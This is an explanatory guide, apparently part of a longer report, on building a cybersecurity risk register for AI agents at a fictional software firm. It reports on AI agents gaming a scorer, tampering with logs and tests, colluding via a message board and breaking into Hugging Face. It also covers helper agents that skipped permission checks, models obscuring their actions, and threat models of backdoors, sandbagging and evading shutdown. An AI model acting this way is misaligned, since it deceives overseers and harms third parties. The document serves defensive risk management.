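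Oakmere can now estimate this by counting the invoices above $10,000 that arrive in a year and finding out how many of them wait past the end of the day. The lead can also check whether the agent has permission to create invoice records. If it can only pay invoices that a person has entered, it can't split one, so the scenario comes off the list.

### Evidence, and harms that nobody has seen yet

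The 20 ARC elements, 3 failure modes and 9 hazards give 540 combinations. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that some make no sense. For example, a tool malfunction can't really happen to instructions. To shorten the list further, they suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases, and they supply a draft register in which a real example or a study supports every risk.

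This is good advice for a company with one security lead and little time. If a scenario has already happened elsewhere, the lead doesn't have to argue that it is possible, and the earlier case may give some idea of the cost.

Relying on precedent misses harms that haven't happened yet. This matters more for agents than for laptops, because what agents can do changes within months. Published cases are also a skewed sample. A deleted database gets into the news because customers notice it, but probably nobody would notice if an agent did slightly worse work on security reviews for a year. And companies don't always volunteer what they know, as Google's delay in disclosing its test incidents showed.

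Research fills part of the gap, because researchers can set up situations that haven't occurred in business. In simulations described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave models the chance to interfere with a fictional project at an AI company. The researchers were looking for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing or objecting. Several models made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. Under the ARC advice, research like this is enough to justify an entry on covert changes to code, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a coding agent at a software company would make such changes.

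Oakmere uses the evidence rule for its register and keeps a short watch list of other scenarios. A scenario goes on the watch list only if it could plausibly happen through permissions the agent already has and would cause a loss the company would struggle to absorb. The lead also records what observation would move it into the register, because without that step people tend to use a watch list to put off thinking about difficult scenarios.

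### Eight pathways from an AI developer

Companies that build AI models have published some of the most detailed work on how a misaligned agent could do damage. Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports on the most severe harms its models might cause. Part of the August 2026 edition covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight pathways to such harm that Anthropic considers. The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists the same eight under slightly different names and explains how they might work.

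Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Self-exfiltration means a model copies its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an outside server and runs itself there. A persistent rogue deployment is a copy of the model that runs inside the company for a sustained period with reduced safeguards and no monitoring.

| Pathway | Use to an ordinary deployer | Oakmere's version |
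|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Needs translating | Steadily poor work on security tasks, such as shallow code reviews |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Needs translating | Tampering with a test or a security check |
| Code backdoors that help future misaligned models | Transfers directly | A hidden way into the product |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Developers only | None, unless Oakmere trains a model |
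| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Developers only | None, unless Oakmere hosts a model itself |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Needs translating | Helper agents or scheduled jobs that run outside the logs |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Developers only | None |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Transfers directly | A misleading summary that managers act on |

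In its review of Anthropic's analysis, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the pathways as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for a later catastrophe. A deployer can usually record the intermediate outcome without tracing it through to a catastrophe. Anthropic worries about a backdoor because a more dangerous model might use it one day, but Oakmere would already have a serious problem if an ordinary criminal found it. Undermined decisions could also harm Oakmere, even though it isn't a government. Its managers use the support agent's weekly summary of complaints to choose which faults to fix, and Oakmere could lose customers if that summary were misleading.

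The lead can adapt the two pathways about safety research by replacing "safety research" with the work the company relies on to catch problems. At Oakmere, that means software tests, code review and invoice checks. The February report's examples of sandbagging include buggy code, fake data, wasted time and false conclusions. All of these could happen at an ordinary company, though they would be very hard to tell apart from the work of an agent that isn't very good.

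The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises a case at Anthropic that helps show how the rogue deployment scenario applies to deployers. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Automated monitoring covered neither the main agent nor its helpers, and Anthropic found out about them only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Neglected settings can therefore leave a deployer with agents that nobody is watching, even if no model is plotting to set up a secret copy of itself.

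Deployers can also use Anthropic's February ratings of how often, and how skilfully, a model would have to misbehave. A backdoor takes only a few actions, but each has to be clever enough to escape notice. Sandbagging can be simple each time, but the model would have to do it very often to have much effect. A company that worries about backdoors therefore needs a control that can catch a single bad change, such as a person reviewing every edit to the login code. For sandbagging, it would do better to look at averages over many tasks.

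The list also changes with how people use the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its Claude Mythos Preview model, has only six pathways. Anthropic left out the pathways that depend on external use because only a small set of outside customers had access to the model. A deployer should likewise start from the eight pathways and drop or add some according to what its own agents do.

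Mowshowitz doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out much else, arguing that once a company has thought carefully about particular dangers, they no longer represent the ones it hasn't thought about. He also finds it odd that Anthropic doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

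### What the cyber agencies add

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is closer to a deployer's everyday problems. The agencies sort risks under headings that include privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. The categories overlap, and a single incident can easily involve all of them, so they work better as prompts than as sections of a register.

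The agencies list several behaviour risks. An agent may exploit loopholes in its goals, for example by blocking security updates to keep a system running. It may misread vague instructions, or combine tools in unexpected ways that turn a small error into a large one. The agencies also warn that an agent might deceive people by misrepresenting its actions to avoid being shut down, or by hiding a vulnerability it has found. It may also behave better when it appears to be under evaluation, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests before launch.

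Structural risks come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' example, a small flaw leads several agents to keep changing their plans and handing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. Eventually one selects a malicious tool, and the problem spreads further. The example starts with no attacker and no agent with a bad goal, so a lead who looked only for those would miss the risk.

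A design example fits Oakmere's support agent well. A company adds another firm's scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, without properly reviewing the component's permissions. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on saved permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Oakmere's live checks found the same weakness in a system that its coding agent uses.

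The agencies also have a passage on "rogue agents", by which they mean compromised agents that spread false information or malicious plans to others. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, has a "Rogue Agents" entry in its list for agent applications. The entry covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. Neither definition matches the everyday meaning of an AI that has turned against its owner. A register should avoid the word "rogue" and state whether it means a misaligned agent, a compromised one or either. OWASP's material can still help a team with security experience to find threats. Khoo and colleagues consider its 2025 white paper on agent risks and similar security frameworks too complex for developers without security training, and their controls too reliant on human oversight.

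### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research also investigated at OpenAI's request and published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Few other cases of agents acting outside their scope have so much documentation.

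In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release, and one of them later drove the activity behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to keep most of its agents isolated from one another, but let them use an internal service to install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already using this service to communicate in May. In early July, agents compromised the service and caused an outage. Agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

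OpenAI had a chance to step in earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents were on the board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of these agents, 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so the great majority never joined the board. Those that did were surprisingly well organised. When the agent that created the board ran low on its computing budget, it handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to the others.

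The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an automated scorer graded their solutions to cybersecurity challenges. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. He describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of this work.

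SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The first reports of the incident had suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI's rogue-agent incident* states the investigators' explanation more firmly, and adds that the agents wanted to cover up their cheating. "Seemed" is safer, because the investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did. The agents wanted a better score and Hugging Face's systems looked useful for getting one, but neither account suggests that they had anything against the company.

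The agents gained write access to a small set of Hugging Face's code repositories, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Axios reports that they also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at another service. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

These findings may not all apply to an ordinary deployer's agents. Underhill (2026) points out in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that several of the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had set them to work on hacking challenges. A company with one payments agent won't face 700 attackers. The outside investigation was also narrow. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked for a review of events from 7 to 13 July only, although SC Media UK gives the starting date as 26 June. Evidence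 about the early weeks, when the behaviour first appeared, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

Even so, the incident supports several scenarios that Oakmere could record. An agent might tamper with whatever measures its success, or enter another organisation's systems because that helps with its task. Copies of an agent might use a shared service to exchange ways around a restriction. These scenarios should include the duty staff's decision on 27 June as a condition, because Oakmere shouldn't assume that an agent will be stopped after an alert.

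The incident also shows that evidence can take months to become public. The agents were communicating by May, but OpenAI didn't publish its technical report until late August. A deployer that wrote its register in June and required a public case for each entry couldn't have cited this incident.

### Whether misalignment needs its own entries

Some people would record a harmful act once and leave its cause to the investigators, because the cause usually has little effect on the size of the loss. Others would give misalignment its own entries, because an agent with an unintended goal is harder to detect and more likely to repeat the act.

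The argument for separate entries is that some controls work against mistakes but not against concealment. If Oakmere asked the coding agent to list everything it changed, an agent that had made an honest mistake would probably list it, but one that was hiding a change would leave it out. Anthropic's April update reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, obscured what they were doing. It also describes a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. A motive like that would still be there the next time the agent got a hard task, while a mistake caused by one badly named folder might never happen again.

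*When is misalignment just a bug*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that misalignment and ordinary software bugs overlap a great deal, but that strategic deception isn't like a bug. On that view, a deployer could handle most misalignment like other defects and reserve special treatment for agents that deceive.

The case for recording acts alone is mostly practical. An organisation may never learn why an agent acted as it did. Anthropic believes the helper agent that deleted all those computing jobs was trying to remove only its own, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. If a company that builds the model can't tell, a 400-person software firm is unlikely to. And if Oakmere listed ten harmful acts separately for each of the four possible causes, it would have 40 entries, many with the same impact and owner.

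The definition of misalignment has also changed. In February, Anthropic's threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, Anthropic excluded honest mistakes but still counted harm that was only a side effect of a misaligned action. By August, in the definition Mowshowitz quotes, misalignment was a hidden property of a model's computation that didn't have to be observable to anyone. That definition may be reasonable for researchers, but it is unusable in a register because nobody at Oakmere could ever tell whether the event had occurred.

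Mowshowitz also thinks the August threat model concentrates too much on intentional harm. He considers most of the damage in the events at OpenAI incidental, including some corruption of the company's own training process. He relays an argument from the AI researcher Nate Soares that an AI that isn't misaligned itself can still cause a misaligned result by being careless when it starts other agents. A register that reserved its most serious entries for scheming agents would rank both kinds of harm too low.

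Recording the act is the better default. Oakmere writes one entry for each harmful act and lists the possible causes in it. It adds a separate entry only when concealment would defeat a control that the first entry relies on. Accidental data deletion therefore gets one entry. Faulty code gets two, one for code that fails Oakmere's automated tests and one for an agent that changes the tests so that its code passes, which the tests can't catch.

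When one entry covers several causes, though, people may estimate its likelihood from the ordinary mistakes they have counted and forget the causes they can't count. The lead should at least write next to the estimate which causes it covers.

### Oakmere's starter list

The lead combines the reach map, the ARC rule and the recorded cases into ten scenarios. Oakmere's ordinary software risk register already covers the general case of a mistake that lets faulty code through, so this list includes only the version in which the agent changes the tests.

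| No. | Scenario | Possible causes | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coding agent adds a hidden way into the product. Reviewers check only a sample of changes and miss it, and an outsider uses it to read customer data. | Misaligned or compromised agent | Anthropic's backdoor pathway; research on covert sabotage |
| 2 | The coding agent weakens a failing test so that its task counts as finished. The faulty code goes live and causes an outage. | Misaligned agent or error | OpenAI's agents and the scorer |
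| 3 | During a routine task, the coding agent deletes live data and the backups. Service stops while staff rebuild it. | Any | The PocketOS deletion |
| 4 | The coding agent starts helper agents that the logs don't cover. One keeps working after staff stop the main agent, and it disrupts production. | Misaligned agent or error | Anthropic's unmonitored helper agents |
| 5 | The coding agent enters another organisation's system to get something it needs for a task. Oakmere faces a legal claim. | Misaligned or compromised agent, or error | The attack on Hugging Face |
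| 6 | Copies of the coding agent use the bug tracker to share a way around a restriction, and the restriction fails for all of them. | Misaligned or compromised agent | The message board at OpenAI |
| 7 | The payments agent divides a large invoice to avoid approval and pays a false bill. | Misaligned agent or error | The agencies' warning about loopholes; OpenAI's agents and the scorer |
| 8 | The payments agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice and pays a criminal until somebody checks the bank statement. | Compromised agent | Agent hijacking; the agencies' procurement example |
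| 9 | The support agent gives a stranger other customers' records. | Compromised agent, insider misuse or error | The agencies' support ticket example |
| 10 | The support agent leaves complaints about its own mistakes out of the weekly summary. Managers don't fix the problem, and customers leave. | Misaligned agent or error | Anthropic's pathway on decisions; the agencies' warning about deception |

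The support for these scenarios varies a lot. The third, fourth and fifth are close to things that have happened. The ninth is based on a hypothetical example from the agencies, although it describes a familiar kind of data breach. The tenth has the weakest support, so the lead puts it on the watch list. Once a month, somebody will compare the summary with a sample of the original conversations, and the scenario will move into the register if complaints about the agent are missing from the summary.

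Oakmere leaves out sandbagging, because its engineers already measure the quality of the coding agent's work and would respond to poor work the same way whatever the reason. It also leaves out self-exfiltration, because all three agents use models that run on vendors' computers. If Oakmere starts hosting a model itself, the lead will have to reconsider leaving out self-exfiltration.

Some of the ten scenarios could happen together. At OpenAI, agents shared workarounds, tampered with their test and attacked another company in one incident, which would have involved the second, fifth and sixth scenarios. The lead notes these links in the register so that nobody adds the three losses together as if they were always separate events.

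## What each register entry should contain

Oakmere now has nine scenarios for its register and one on its watch list. A scenario describes what could go wrong, but managers also have to decide which risk to deal with first, how much to spend on it and who will be responsible for the result. Each field in an entry should help someone make decisions like these. People tend to leave other fields empty or fill them with guesses.

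Quinn and colleagues provide a 12-field template for ordinary cybersecurity risks. It also works for agents once the lead adds some information about the agent.

### The 12 basic fields

| Field | What goes in it | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number that stays with the risk | Which findings and budget requests belong to this risk |
| Priority | A rank, or high, moderate or low | What to deal with first |
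| Risk description | The scenario | What exactly to estimate and prevent |
| Risk category | A theme the entry shares with others | Which entries to look at together |
| Likelihood | The chance that the scenario happens | Whether to spend on preventing it |
| Impact | The harm if it does | Whether to spend on limiting the damage |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood combined with impact | Whether the risk is within tolerance |
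| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Whether to live with the risk or act on it |
| Response cost | The estimated price of the response | Whether the response is worth the money |
| Response description | The work to do | What to ask staff or suppliers for |
| Risk owner | The person accountable | Whom to ask when nothing has happened |
| Status | The current state of the risk and the work | Whether anyone still needs to act |

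Likelihood and impact should describe current risk, which accounts for an organisation's existing controls but not for any new response. Some registers instead record inherent risk, which is the risk without any controls. Quinn and colleagues generally use current risk because most organisations already have some controls. Oakmere does the same, because it already has software tests and doesn't need to know what its coding agent might do without them. Every likelihood should also cover the same period, such as a year. Otherwise, a 5% chance per month will look smaller than a 20% chance per year, even though it is the higher likelihood.

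Exposure can also mislead, because the sample register gives it as a percentage. A hurried reader could take the 56% exposure for the workstation in the taxi as a 56% chance of losing it. Quinn and colleagues encourage organisations to express risk in financial terms where they can, and Oakmere will use dollars.

Priority often follows exposure, as it does throughout the sample register, but leaders may have reasons to change the order. For example, they might rank an irreversible loss above a slightly larger one that could be reversed. A separate priority column makes that choice visible.

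The sample register takes its categories from NIST's families of security controls, so the PC stolen from reception is under physical protection and the lost workstation is under communications protection. That helps someone buying controls, but a manager looking for every missing computer would have to search both categories. Agent risks would be scattered in the same way, so Oakmere gives them IDs from A1 to A9, matching their numbers in the starter list, and can filter the register by the letter A.

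The register needs to define its status values. The sample lists buying insurance as the response to a natural disaster that cuts communications lines and marks the entry "Closed", although a storm could still cut the lines. Oakmere closes an entry only when the scenario can no longer happen. When staff have finished the planned work but some risk is left, it marks the entry "Response in place".

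Quinn and colleagues also mention columns for residual risk and comments, but their template includes neither. Oakmere adds both. Without the residual risk column, a reader could see that the company had spent money on a risk but not how much risk was left.

### The longer record behind each entry

Twelve fields fit on one row but leave no room for the reasoning. Quinn and colleagues recommend keeping the register as a summary and putting the assumptions, plans and people involved in a risk detail record. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion guide, includes a template for that record.

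The first part breaks the scenario into the resources affected, the source of the threat, the route it takes, the event and the conditions that allow it. This helps when choosing a response, because a control might work on any one of them. The template also separates primary from secondary impact. If customer data is stolen, the primary impact includes investigating the theft and helping the customers, while the secondary impact includes fines and lost customers. The secondary losses can be larger, and if the lead omits them, a worthwhile control may look too expensive.

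The template records likelihood, impact and exposure three times: before the response, as expected after it, and as measured after it. The owner can compare the last two sets of figures to see whether the response worked as well as expected. This is harder for rare events than the template implies. If Oakmere expects a response to cut a risk from once in 10 years to once in 20, a year without an incident is almost no evidence that the response worked. The owner can measure the control instead, for example by planting harmless faults in a test copy and counting how many the reviewers find.

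The remaining fields record resources, planned and actual costs, dependencies, the source of the information and several dates. Listing dependencies matters when a response needs something from another team, because the owner may otherwise promise a date that relies on work nobody has scheduled. The follow-up date is when the owner looks at the entry again.

A company can start from NIST's (2020) templates for the register and the detail record, which come as spreadsheets and as JSON files that other software can read. The templates accompany the guide's first edition, but the 2025 revision still refers to them.

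### Fields for agents

Quinn and colleagues define a threat source as either a malicious person or an unintended or unavoidable situation, such as a technical failure or human error. A misaligned agent fits neither group well, since it isn't a person and its action may not be an accident. The basic fields also don't include which version of the model was assessed.

Oakmere adds 12 fields. The sample values below are for A8, in which the payments agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice and pays a criminal.

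| Field | Reason for it | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | An estimate applies to the version it came from | Version 4.2 of the vendor's model, since 3 August 2026 |
| Surrounding software | New tools or instructions can change behaviour while the model stays the same | Invoice reader, supplier database and bank connection; instructions last edited on 12 June 2026 |
| Permissions and reach | They limit the harm, whatever the cause | Pays up to $10,000 on an invoice, with no daily limit |
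| Degree of autonomy | It shows whether a person can act before the harm or only after it | Pays without approval up to the limit |
| Assumed cause | It determines which evidence and controls apply | Compromised agent |
| Time to detection | Losses can grow until somebody notices | Up to a week, when finance staff check the bank statement |
| Reversibility | It helps leaders choose between prevention and recovery | Partial; the bank may recall a recent payment |
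| Who can stop the agent | Staff shouldn't have to work this out during an incident | Finance manager or engineer on duty; nobody has timed it |
| Vendor claims | If a claim proves false, the lead can find every entry that relies on it | The model resists instructions hidden in documents; Oakmere hasn't tested this |
| Entries that share the model | One update or weakness can affect all of them | A1 to A7 |
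| Evidence | It shows how far to trust the estimate | The cyber agencies' procurement example; an export of the agent's permissions |
| When the evidence lapses | It stops people from using an old estimate for a changed agent | 25 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, tools, instructions or payment limit |

The model field should contain an exact version. Many services let a customer select "latest", but that could be a different model next month. If the vendor won't name the version, the entry should record that, and the lead should treat the estimate as less reliable.

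The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the cyber agencies' guidance has a useful list of an agent's parts besides its model: inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and outputs. Memory is easy to overlook, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks may act on something it read weeks ago, so replacing the model might not remove the effects of a malicious instruction.

Each entry should describe the system's autonomy in a sentence rather than with a label such as "human in the loop". That label could mean that a person approves every payment beforehand, which can prevent a bad payment, or that a person reads a report on Friday, after the payments have gone out.

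The threat source line in the detail record template has two prompts, "with intent?" and "with motivation?". These suit a burglar, but investigators may never learn whether an AI agent had anything like an intention. The assumed cause is easier to fill in because it only has to state which causes the estimate covers. If an entry covers both mistakes and attacks, the lead should estimate each separately before combining the estimates.

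The estimate of time to detection shouldn't assume that something will visibly break. In the companion guide, Quinn and colleagues note that criminals sometimes improve the health of a victim's systems so that the systems stay available for the criminals' own use, and everything may seem to work better than ever until the company discovers the loss. An agent that adds one harmful change might likewise do the rest of its work well. The field should therefore list the check that would find the problem and how often that check is run. If no check would find it, the field should contain "unknown".

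The vendor claims field lists statements that nobody at Oakmere has checked. If Oakmere learns that one of them is wrong, as Anthropic did about its test environment, it needs to find every estimate that depended on that statement, and searching one column is much quicker than rereading every entry.

At Oakmere, the coding and payments agents run on the same model, so eight entries share it. The support agent's vendor hasn't named its model, which makes A9 uncertain. The companion guide warns about this kind of interdependence, citing the North American blackout of 2003, when several moderate failures turned into an emergency, and the banking crisis of 2008. Quinn and colleagues suggest adding an entry when two risks could happen together. For example, if a website and a customer help desk could both fail at once, the combined failure may need its own entry in addition to the two separate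 ones. Oakmere doesn't need a combined entry for every pair of its eight, but it does need one if the same bad update could affect both the coding and payments agents, because the engineer on duty might have to stop both at once.

A lapse date differs from a follow-up date because an event can bring it forward. When evidence lapses, the owner marks the estimate as out of date and decides whether the agent can keep working until somebody makes a new estimate. This only works if somebody notices the event. Oakmere's logs don't record the model version, so an unannounced model update wouldn't trigger a review. Until the engineers fix the logs, the head of engineering has to check the version with the vendor each month.

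Twelve basic fields plus 12 new ones is a lot for a small team. Five of the new fields describe the agent, not the risk: its model, surrounding software, reach, autonomy and who can stop it. Oakmere puts those five in one record per agent and links the entries to it. With three agents and nine entries, the team fills in 78 new values (3 × 5 + 9 × 7) instead of 108 (9 × 12). The team benefits more later, when the coding agent gets a new model and they have to correct one record instead of six.

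### A register that starts from capabilities

*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), proposes a register specifically for agents. Its method is to list what an agent can do and match each capability to risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. The paper's sample register, for a healthcare agent, has four columns. The first row below is from that register, and the second applies the same method to Oakmere.

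| Capability | Mapped risk | Repository category | Example scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to patient records | Covert data exfiltration | Privacy and security | The agent accidentally reveals a patient's identity in a case summary |
| Starting production deployments | Harmful code change | Security | The coding agent releases code that lets outsiders skip the login check |

Like the ARC rule, this mapping makes it harder to overlook something the agent can do. Khan and colleagues also match each risk category to a rule that software checks before the agent uses a tool, and they base the pre-launch tests on the same risks. A lead could therefore look for capabilities that have no rule or test, which would be hard to find in a register organised by incident.

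The sample register's four columns don't help a manager decide what to do. They omit likelihood and impact, so a manager can't rank the six sample risks. They also omit the response, cost, owner, status and date. Other parts of the framework fill some of these gaps. For example, each deployment has a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, and one illustrative target is to halt unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. The sample rows don't link to either. Khan and colleagues also want actions sent to a person if their risk class is tagged as critical in the register, but the sample has no column for that tag.

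Some of the risk names would confuse an investigator. "Covert" data exfiltration sounds deliberate, but the example is an accident. Another row, "multi-agent collusion", describes two agents that unintentionally approve a prescription without the required oversight. A field for the assumed cause would clear this up.

The paper sets out a plan for testing the framework but reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that companies using it have fewer incidents. The mapping is still a good first draft. Oakmere can use it to check its list of scenarios for gaps, then write up each scenario it keeps in the fuller form.

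### Rewriting a weak entry

Many first registers contain an entry such as "AI may behave unexpectedly; medium." This doesn't identify the agent, what it might do or who would be harmed. "Medium" could refer to the likelihood, the impact or the writer's general concern. Two people could agree on the rating while thinking of different events, and nobody could show that the risk had gone away.

Oakmere replaces it with A1, in which the coding agent makes a harmful change that reaches production. The entry below combines the register, the detail record and the agent's own record. The figures can't be added until the estimate is done.

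| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and title | A1: Harmful change reaches production |
| Risk description | During a routine task, the coding agent adds code that lets an outsider skip the product's login check, for example with a fixed password. The agent can write to every repository and deploy without approval, and staff review only a sample of its changes. They miss this one. An outsider finds the opening and copies customer records. Oakmere has to investigate, tell its customers and repair the product, and some customers leave. |
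| Risk category | Access control |
| Affected resources | The product's login system; customer records |
| Assumed cause | Misaligned agent, or an agent compromised through text in a bug report. The software risk register covers mistakes. |
| Existing controls | Automated tests; review of a sample of changes on the next working day; a yearly security test by an outside firm |
| Primary impact | Investigation, notices to customers, emergency repairs |
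| Secondary impact | Lost customers, legal claims, fines |
| Current likelihood, impact and exposure | To be estimated |
| Response type, description and cost | To be chosen after the estimate |
| Residual likelihood, impact and exposure | To be estimated for the chosen response |
| Priority | To be set after the estimate |
| Risk owner | Head of engineering, until leaders confirm an owner |
| Status | Open; identified on 28 September 2026 |
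| Model and version | Version 4.2 of the vendor's model, since 3 August 2026 |
| Surrounding software | Code editor, test runner and deployment tool; can start helper agents; instructions last edited on 12 August 2026 |
| Permissions and reach | Writes to all repositories; starts production deployments; reads customers' text in bug reports |
| Degree of autonomy | Edits, tests and deploys code without approval |
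| Time to detection | One working day if reviewers pick the change; otherwise up to a year or more, depending on the yearly test |
| Reversibility | Code: staff can restore an earlier version. Customer records: nobody can undo the disclosure. |
| Who can stop the agent | The engineer on duty, who took four minutes in a live check. The head of engineering can order the removal of a change from production. |
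| Vendor claims | 30 days' notice before a model change; in the contract, but untested |
| Entries that share the model | A2 to A8; A9 unknown |
| Evidence | Likelihood: published simulations of covert sabotage. Conditions: reach map, and live checks on 24 September 2026. No known case at Oakmere. |
| When the evidence lapses | 25 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, tools, instructions or permissions |
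| Follow-up date | 1 December 2026 |

The lead should estimate the chance of any change that lets an outsider skip the login check, since the description mentions a fixed password only as an example. The example makes the scenario easy to picture, and engineers could plant a fixed password in a test copy to see whether anyone notices. But the agent could open the login system in many other ways, so an estimate for a fixed password alone would understate the risk Oakmere cares about.

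The completed fields also show that stopping the agent doesn't contain this risk. The engineer on duty can stop it in four minutes, but the harmful code stays in the product until somebody removes it. Although a quick stop would prevent further losses from the payments agent, here Oakmere depends much more on finding the change, which could take a year or longer if reviewers don't pick it to check.

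The evidence for likelihood is thin because it comes only from simulations. A separate line for evidence lets readers see this before they rely on the likelihood figure in the entry.

### One register or two

Some companies will want a separate register for AI. The people who understand agents may not be the people who maintain the security register, and entries for risks such as a stolen PC don't need a "model and version" column. Some AI harms also fall outside security, which Quinn and colleagues define in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. For example, a support agent that gives customers rude answers doesn't obviously threaten any of these.

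If the AI and security teams keep separate registers, the same loss can end up in both. A stranger who reads Oakmere's customer records causes much the same harm whether an agent or an employee exposed them. If the AI team rates that loss "high" and the security team rates it "moderate", leaders may spend money according to which team wrote the entry. Quinn and colleagues warn that business units with different scales can rate the same conditions differently.

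They expect each organisation and each high-value system to have its own register, with shared categories and criteria so that somebody can combine the registers later. They also allow a separate register for opportunities, because people often have to assess those on a slightly different scale. That reason doesn't justify a separate register for agent risks, since losses caused by agents can be measured on the same scale as other losses.

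Oakmere adds its nine agent entries to its existing software risk register and keeps the extra fields in linked records. Non-security harms go to the manager of the affected business area. A company with hundreds of agents could reasonably give its AI team a separate working register if both registers use the same 12 basic fields, the same scales and the same time period for likelihood. Each scenario should still be recorded in only one register, with a link from the other.

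### Whether agents may read or edit the register

An agent could help with the register by drafting entries or pointing out contradictions. But anyone who reads entry A1 learns that staff check only a sample of changes and that a harmful one could stay hidden for a year. This would help an attacker who had compromised the coding agent, or a misaligned agent looking for a way around review.

Oakmere doesn't let agents read entries about their own controls, or about the controls on other agents that use the same model, because some checks are less effective when the agent knows the details. If the coding agent can find out which folders reviewers sample, it can put a harmful change in a different one. Secrecy is a weak defence, though, since the agent could probably work out from past changes that reviewers look at only some of them. A control that fails as soon as someone knows about it still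 needs improving, even if its entry is hidden.

Editing is more dangerous. An agent told to reduce the number of open risks could mark them as closed, and a compromised agent could postpone a lapse date by a year. In the design that Khan and colleagues propose, the register also feeds the rules that allow or block the agent's actions, so an agent that could edit it might be able to give itself more permissions.

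No agent should be able to change a live entry about itself. If Oakmere wants an agent's help, the agent can write suggestions in a separate file, and a person can decide which to copy across. The change history should be stored where the agent can't alter it. Khan and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures for records of an agent's actions, so that anyone can detect later tampering. A company could sign its register entries in the same way, though a signature can't show that an entry was accurate when it was signed.

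All of this may fail if the company stores the register where an agent can change it. Oakmere's coding agent can write to every repository, so although a software firm might naturally keep the JSON version alongside its code, the lead puts the register in a document system that none of the agents can log in to. Reminders about lapsed evidence don't require giving an agent access, because a spreadsheet formula can compare two dates.

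## Estimating likelihood and loss

Entry A1 still has no likelihood, impact or exposure. Nobody knows how often a coding agent at a firm like Oakmere adds a backdoor to the product. But the security lead can work out which rates the evidence rules out, estimate what one bad event would cost, and show how much the resulting estimate depends on each assumption.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence comes from the same agent doing the same work, so the lead starts with Oakmere's own records and turns to other sources where the records run out.

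| Rank | Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deployer's own logs and reviews | A rate for this agent, model and kind of task | Misses whatever nobody logged or noticed |
| 2 | Incidents at other organisations | That the event can happen, and roughly what it costs | No count of the tasks that went well |
| 3 | Tests in realistic settings | A rate under the conditions of the test | The conditions may be unlike the deployer's |
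| 4 | Constructed experiments | How a model may act once a particular situation arises | Researchers choose situations that produce failures |
| 5 | Vendor statements | Questions to put to the vendor | The vendor has an interest in the answer |

A log that shows no incidents helps in estimating likelihood only if it would have recorded one. ComplexDiscovery suggests asking whether an organisation could use its logs to reconstruct what happened when an agent crossed its authorised boundary, and whether the records would still exist when needed. If Oakmere kept its agent logs for 30 days, a search that found nothing would cover only those 30 days, however long the agent had been running.

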